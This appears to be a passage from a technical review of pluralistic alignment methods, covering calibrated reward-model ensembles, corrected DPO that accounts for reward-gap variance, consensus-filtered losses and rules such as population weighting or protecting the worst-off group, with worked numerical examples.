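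Several reward models can represent opposed tastes without identifying any annotators. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a weighted set of reward models so that if 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with about 70% of the weight score A higher. They fit the first model to the vote shares and each later model to the remaining errors. A developer can then train one policy per reward model and either pick one at random for each request, let users choose, or show several answers.

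On four datasets, sets of two to four models often matched the vote shares better than any single reward that always predicts the majority choice. This is a weak baseline because it predicts 100% for a pair split 60 to 40, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can predict 60%. The method also requires several annotators per pair, and training time grows with each added model.

A set of models can match the vote shares without matching the real groups. If people don't care about an answer's length and pick at random, a set that matches the vote shares perfectly contains some models that favour long answers and others that favour short ones, as if people disagreed about length.

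Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, want one reward model to adapt to a new person from a few examples of that person's choices. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and show that adding people's response times fixes the problem. Their broader claim that no transformer can adapt from choices alone goes too far, because the proof covers only the network they analysed. In their setting, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's reward from choices alone, as long as the examples vary enough. Response times may still reduce the number of examples needed, if the developer can record them reliably.

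### Correcting DPO with linked labels

Shirali and colleagues aim for the average reward and keep a single policy. Their corrected version of DPO uses V, the variance of the reward gap across people, estimated from two labels by the same person. It replaces the predicted win probability σ(h) with

σ(h) + ½ σ″(h) · V

where h is the policy's implied reward gap. The second term accounts for the shrinkage, so h no longer has to shrink to fit the votes.

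Suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary DPO gives a gap of 0.83. With the correct V, the corrected version gives 1.06, which is much closer to the true mean. With a standard deviation of 3, A wins 61% of the votes, and the correction no longer gives a single answer because gaps of −1.5, −0.4 and 2.3 all fit that figure.

In their simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle, the correction moved DPO's preferred responses to the two places where the average reward was highest. They didn't test it on a language model.

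A second method recovers the average gap exactly, but it needs a label from every type of user on every comparison. It keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one type has a gap of 3 and the other a gap of −1. Both pick A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256, and both pick B with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035. The ratio of these probabilities is 7.4, and its logarithm is 2, the sum of the two gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap of 1, whereas pooling gave 0.45.

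This discards 71% of the comparisons. If there were ten types, all indifferent between the two options, only one comparison in 512 would be kept. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly can reliably find the best policy only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree.

In Shirali and colleagues' language-model experiment, this loss raised agreement with the average reward by 4.3 points. The experiment avoided wasting labels by redrawing the simulated users' choices until they agreed, which would be harder with human annotators. As a practical alternative, the researchers suggest fitting a reward for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every label, but the developer has to train and store a model for each type.

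### Choosing a rule openly

A developer who knew each group's rewards perfectly would still have to choose a rule for what the model should do. Wu and Bodhwani list rules that express different priorities: weighting by population, weighting groups equally, seeking consensus, protecting the worst-off group, choosing at random, letting users choose, and deliberation. Multi-party RLHF makes the choice explicit by learning a reward for each party and then maximising a stated function of those rewards.

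Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and let the rewards be gains over the model's current answer.

| Response | Gain for the 80% | Gain for the 20% | Weighted by population | Groups weighted equally | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | −1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −1 |
| G | 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Weighting by population selects F, weighting the groups equally selects G, and protecting the worst-off group selects H. Collecting more data would not settle which is right.

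*Who Should We Listen to More?* names MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization as methods that build the worst-off group's interests into training. Khalaf and colleagues' results with language groups suggest that this can work. But Kim and colleagues point out that such methods usually need group labels. Also, if the worst-off group is small, the whole policy depends on the least certain estimate.

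The worst-off rule also depends on where each group's scale starts, which was Shirali and colleagues' objection to it. Measuring gains from the model's current answer fixes the starting point, but favours whoever already benefits from that answer. If the current answer were F, for example, G and H would both count as losses for the larger group, and the rule would keep F.

Developers also have to choose what their safety rules exclude. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting what was ruled out, who decided, and whether the decision suppresses some groups' views more than others'. Shirali and colleagues, who favour the average reward, also call the choice a social and policy question, and think no one should treat the trained policy as a statement of what the population values.

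*Position*, the paper that simulated two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes, proposes that research on serving diverse users should disclose four things:

- **Subgroup composition:** which groups supplied the labels, and in what proportions.
- **Results within subgroups:** the estimated preferences of each group and their uncertainty, as well as the pooled fit.
- **The identification gap:** how much the data leave undetermined, such as the share of people who dislike detail in the earlier example.
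- **Sensitivity to the assumed mixture:** how the results change under different assumptions about the groups, such as how many there are.

The last two items would be valuable for methods that infer hidden groups, because these methods always produce a single answer, even when the data fit several. None of the four items covers which pairs people compared, who judged each kind of pair, or what rule combined the groups, all of which can change the result.
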